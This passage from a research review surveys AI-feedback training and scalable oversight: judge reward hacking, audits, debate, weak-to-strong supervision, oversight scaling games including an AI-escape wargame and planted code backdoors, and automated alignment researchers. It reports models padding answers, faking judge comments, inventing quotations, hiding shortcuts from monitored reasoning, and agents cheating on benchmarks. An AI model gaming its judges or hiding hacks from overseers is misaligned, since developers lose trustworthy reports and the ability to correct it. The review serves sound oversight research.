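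The result comes from a single training run, and its snapshots lacked the safety training that a released model receives. The upward trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The study also doesn't show that AI judges caused the trend, because a model could learn to track a test program just as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found some evidence that points away from reinforcement learning: most of the safety-relevant properties it examined in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and imitation of examples. Both findings could be true, since they concern different models and different behaviour. In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which might help settle such questions.

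### Better judges, earlier warnings and comparisons in pairs

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for false credit, and the runs with GPT-OSS-120B are good evidence for this. A developer can also test a judge before using it. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each of their judges preferred the worse of two explanations with known true scores, counting each tie as half an error. The lenient judge had an error rate of 21%. A judge that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision had an error rate of 50%, the same as chance.

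This error rate, together with a short trial run and whether a judge's scores were too high or too low, predicted how training would go wrong. The policy trained with the lenient judge learned to pad its answers. The judge that checked only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. In all ten further runs with other models and settings, the policy trained with the lenient judge ended with a lower true score than one trained on the true score itself, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. The test did not predict how large the difference would be.

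Another option is to stop training before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric in view. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated closely with the panel's grades (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The policies had plenty of room to improve, since in medicine even the untrained model earned 75% of the maximum reward with the rubric in view, about twice what any policy trained with the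 weak judge earned without seeing it. But $\Delta$ measures how well a policy has absorbed its rubric, so it can't detect omissions in the rubric.

The obvious remedy for omissions is to add criteria for what an answer should avoid, as He and colleagues did when their policy began producing self-praise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria, giving them more weight or updating rubrics during training, but they tested none of these.

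A judge can also compare two answers instead of scoring each one alone. At Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, tried both approaches while training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by pass or fail on models with a planted behaviour. Haiku learned to hack both rewards, by manufacturing alarming results or announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

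They then had the judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This reward worked better, but the policy still raised too many false alarms unless some of the investigated models were harmless. When half of the training used harmless models, the policy scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never accused a harmless model.

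A comparison probably helps because a dramatic but empty report looks worse beside a careful one. It can't help when both answers share a flaw. Rubric-ARM also compares answers in pairs, yet it still produced a policy that praised its own compliance. Rosu and Wang's evidence comes from auditing, which isn't one of the three tasks that concern most developers of AI feedback.

### Audits with true labels

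All these remedies still depend on what a judge can see. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically why that is a limit. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepts, and let $q$ be the share of those accepted answers that are actually wrong. The judge's reward is $p$, while the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 60% to 80% and $q$ from 30% to 60%, the reward goes up by a third while correct answers fall from 42% to 32%. In general, the reward rises while correctness falls whenever

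$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p} > 0$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training.

A developer who sees only the judge's verdicts can't tell whether this is happening. Imagine two situations in which the judge accepts exactly the same answers, but in one they are all correct and in the other half of them are wrong. Every prompt, answer, score and update would be identical, so no analysis of the training data could distinguish the two. It follows that no correction based on those data alone can be guaranteed to remove wrong answers without also removing right ones. That includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. (The proof rules out guarantees, not useful warning signs such as $\Delta$.)

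An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the audited errors to adjust each training update:

$$u = -\lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_{\text{audited errors}}$$

The gradient $\nabla p_{\text{audited errors}}$ points in the direction that would make those errors more common, and the minus sign reverses it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $P_\perp$ removes any part of the correction that would slow the growth in accepted answers. If acceptance keeps growing at the same pace while wrong answers become rarer, correct answers must be replacing them.

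In one test, researchers trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After ordinary training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer during training, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of them worked almost as well, with 95.2% correct.

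The experiment was an easy case for audits. There was only one type of error, which the researchers had taught the model beforehand, so the results of auditing some errors applied to the rest. The audits were always right, and the mathematics assumes that the judge never rejects a correct answer. With real code, an audit might be an exploit test or a security engineer's review, and it could miss flaws. The method also can't help where nobody can establish the right answer. Still, the results suggest that a modest number of reliable labels on answers the judge has already accepted can help more than any number of further verdicts from the same judge.

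### Leaving the written reasoning alone

Reasoning models sometimes write that they are about to take a shortcut. A small training run at Google, separate from any production model, provides evidence against having a judge penalise such statements. In that run, training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the judge could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the model probably mentioned fewer of them in the first run because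 the judge could see its reasoning.

This is a single small run, and leaving the reasoning alone preserves an incomplete source of evidence but does not by itself reduce hacking. In tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, the two o3 snapshots mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but acted the way the grader would reward in 39% to 42%.

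## 2023 to 2026: whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model

The most ambitious hope for AI feedback is that a supervisor could guide a model whose work it can't reliably check. Researchers study this on questions with known answers, as in sandwiching. They usually have a weak language model supervise a stronger one, then compare the outcome with the known answers.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

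In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested the simplest arrangement. They trained a small model on correct labels until it did a task moderately well, then had it label new examples. A much larger model, fresh from pretraining, learned from those labels, mistakes included. Another copy of the large model learned from correct labels, which showed how well it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

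$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the small supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

The student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned much about the task in pretraining, and the labels only need to bring out that knowledge. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap with a supervisor close to their own size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, usually recovering about 10% and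 almost never more than 20%. This is a bad sign for AI feedback in particular, because reward models have to predict preferences.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results. Adding a term to the loss that favoured the student's own confident predictions over the labels raised the median on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Using a series of models, each labelling data for a somewhat larger one, improved results in chess but not on the ChatGPT preferences.

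When the student model was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best point would have helped, but finding that point requires correct labels, which nobody would have in practice.

Supervising a superhuman model may also be harder than supervising GPT-4 with a small model in other ways. The pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, but none of superhuman work. A future model will probably also be very good at predicting what people think, so human mistakes may be easier for it to copy than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4. If raters who have never heard of SQL injection label thousands of login functions as safe or unsafe, a strong model could learn to recognise either safe code or code that such raters approve, and the latter fits the labels better.

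### Debate and consultancy

Another approach is to help the weak judge. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If one debater argued that a login function was secure, the other could reply with the username `alice' --`. The judge could follow how that username changes the query even if it could not have thought of the attack itself.

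Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed and the judge may ask it questions. In most studies, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a situation in which raters can't tell good answers from bad. A consultant defending the login function would leave the username out of its argument.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in the text. The table shows how often the judge picked the right answer.

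| Judge | Alone | With a consultant | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by sampling up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. The debate result is encouraging for training, which would also push models towards whatever convinces the judge.

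But the judges in this experiment lacked only the text, and some were as capable as the debaters. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story to support it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in maths, code, logic and science where the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was less able. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the source text, and it helped less than giving the judge the text would have. On the other tasks the advantage was small or absent. Much of the gain in the story experiment may therefore have come from the debaters passing evidence to the judge.

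A consultant who is wrong half of the time is also fairly easy to beat, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a version in which the strong model chose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, the model convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge was slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen incorrectly. In training, a judge that accepts whatever answer the policy already tends to give will reinforce the policy's errors as well as its correct answers.

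### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for a way to predict when debate works. A strong model answers a question, and another copy of the same model acts as a critic and decides whether the answer is right. Both then argue their case for two rounds, and a weaker model gives the verdict. In the baseline, the strong model defends its answer without a critic. Neither setup makes a model defend a position it would reject, so the baseline is fairer than one in which a consultant is assigned an answer to defend.

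The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The last column gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points, when a critic took part.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Solved alone, strong model / judge | Change with critic |
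|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

The two small changes were not statistically significant. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and the researchers treat this as the more robust estimate. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting right answers stayed about the same. The drop is useful because training rewards every wrong answer that the judge accepts.

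Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to whether the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. In the two pairs that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at this. It isn't enough for the strong model to check answers better than it produces them, because it did so in all five pairs.

The judge also has to check what the critic claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairs, judges did so 78% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but 16% to 31% with one, and the Qwen3-4B judge's rate fell from 61% to 67% without a critic to 25% to 53% with one. With a critic, these two judges tended to summarise each side's arguments.

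Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only the opening statements or the full debate. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the code problems. A developer could therefore get most of the gain from one answer, one critique and one verdict, which takes much less computation than a debate.

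Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either part would be enough alone. The successful pairs were also the most capable. All the tasks had answers that a program could check.

Another reason for caution is that the experiment did not reward the critic for misleading the judge. A separate judge is worth having if the critic might do that. In the successful pairs, the judge's final accuracy was within three points of the critic's, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly.

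### Training with a critic that wants to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tests a critic that is rewarded when the judge rejects an answer. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the larger model's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate runs, the larger model also learned to act as the critic, with a reward of $1 - r$, so the critic gained from rejections whether or not the answer was correct. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

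Without a critic, the policy soon learned to write comments that posed as the judge's. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably worth more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

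Debate kept reward hacking in check but didn't eliminate it. In early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Some critics were told to confirm correct answers, but by the end of training they attacked correct answers as the other critics did. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations, and the judge often accepted them.

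A rebuttal from the policy made this weakened judge more reliable, although Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made no difference. Rebuttals may be more useful once a critic has learned to bluff. Having the judge compare two answers had helped Rosu and Wang train auditors, but here it led to faster hacking than the ordinary method.

The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level before overtaking it. The experiment therefore covers a modest gap in ability, on problems where each answer is either right or wrong.

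### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions where the judge had no text to consult and no verified quotations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. The 507 participants were not experts, and the researchers arranged the groups so that about half of each began with a false belief about the topic.

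After reading a debate, participants picked the right statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise in the debate group is statistically significant but looks larger than it is, because the group started below chance and would have improved to 50% by dropping their first answers and guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% with quotations they could rely on, which suggests that debate helps people much more when it gives them reliable evidence to check.

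Model judges gained less consistently. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other proprietary models showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed significance. These judges mostly knew the answers already, so debate could raise their accuracy less and lower it more. Earlier tests of people working on code with a model critic, and the tests in which lay people questioned a model, also found that a model's help can both correct and mislead people.

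### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to supervise or catch the other, which they called Houdini. Every model received a rating for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess:

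$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower, it wins 9% of the time. The researchers then fitted a line for how each rating rises with a model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences. A 400-point gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller gap in ratings for a particular game.

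| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best number of supervision stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would have a 51% chance of success overall. The reported rates decline further when the supervised system is stronger.

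Debate comes out best, but Engels and colleagues based their debate game on one used by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, which has only two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right about half of the time. In the code game, Houdini had to plant a flaw that passed the program's ordinary tests but produced a wrong result on one chosen input. Greater ability helped Houdini more than it helped the Guard. Stronger models more often produced flaws that worked, but they didn't hide them better.

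The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they come from straight lines fitted to games between 2025 models, and many of the planted flaws would have been obvious to a person. The direction of the trend is more credible, and it fits the chess results of Burns and colleagues, where a wider gap between supervisor and student left the student with a smaller share of the possible improvement.

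### Making scarce expert comments go further

Often the difficulty is milder: a few experts can judge the answers, but not nearly enough of them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train against a cheap judge and keep correcting it:

1. An expert writes detailed comments and scores for a sample of the policy's answers.
2. The judge learns from them, through a new grading prompt or through further training.
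3. The policy trains against the judge for a while.
4. The expert assesses some of the policy's new answers, and the judge learns from those as well.

The researchers tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and on plans for alignment experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how much of the improvement each method recovered, compared with training directly on the expert's scores, and how much less expert feedback it used.

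| How the judge learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | 39% |
| New grading prompts | 35%, with 50 times less | 35%, with 30 times less |
| Further training on comments | 80%, with 20 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

For stories, further training could also recover the full improvement with a third of the feedback. The policy found ways to exploit the judge sooner when the judge learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the written comments. As in Moya and colleagues' experiment with audits, a limited supply of reliable judgements on fresh answers helped more than continuing with an uncorrected judge.

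Even with these savings, the method needs many expert assessments. New grading prompts for the stories took about 3,000, so the version that recovered 80% would have needed around 7,500. A larger Claude model wrote the assessments in place of human experts. That model was also stronger than the policy, so the method addresses a shortage of good supervision, not the problem of supervising a model stronger than the supervisor.

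### Automated alignment researchers

Some researchers have asked AI agents to find better ways of supervising and training models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on the weak-to-strong problem, with one small Qwen model as the supervisor and a larger one as the student. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

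Their best method also recovered 94% on maths and 47% on code, two areas they had not worked on. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Some agents also cheated. One had the student ignore its supervisor because the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and used the result. Most importantly, a server with the correct labels scored every idea the agents tried, and no such server would exist for problems that nobody can solve.

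In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the wider task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, unsupported claims and reward hacking. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one GPU and saw its benchmark scores. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents never saw.

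For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

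The methods that produced the gains may also have weakened instruction following. IFEval scores fell with all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the problems, including deception and unsupported claims. All ten methods passed the check meant to reject harmful ones because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A final experiment came closer to a weaker model supervising a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on automated audits of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable on the researchers' index (156 and 158). The early version had also already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the audit score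 itself.

All of this depends on having a good measure of the problem. Agents can improve a benchmark score quickly, but they have no score to improve if nobody has learned to measure the behaviour. The version published as a paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Use at the laboratories

The claim that no frontier laboratory has documented using such protocols in production comes from a single sentence in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper mainly about whether staff understand the research that AI does for them. The claim is weak evidence that nobody uses them, because laboratories publish little about how they train their best models, but it fits the published record. Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4 and Google DeepMind's debate training were experiments. OpenAI said in 2024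 that it was starting to give its human labellers AI critics, which is close to the single critique that worked for Elasky and colleagues, but people still made the decision.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also argues that people will have too much AI output to oversee long before it becomes too difficult for them to oversee. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, people now write fewer review comments per line of code than they used to, and far fewer on code from automated accounts.
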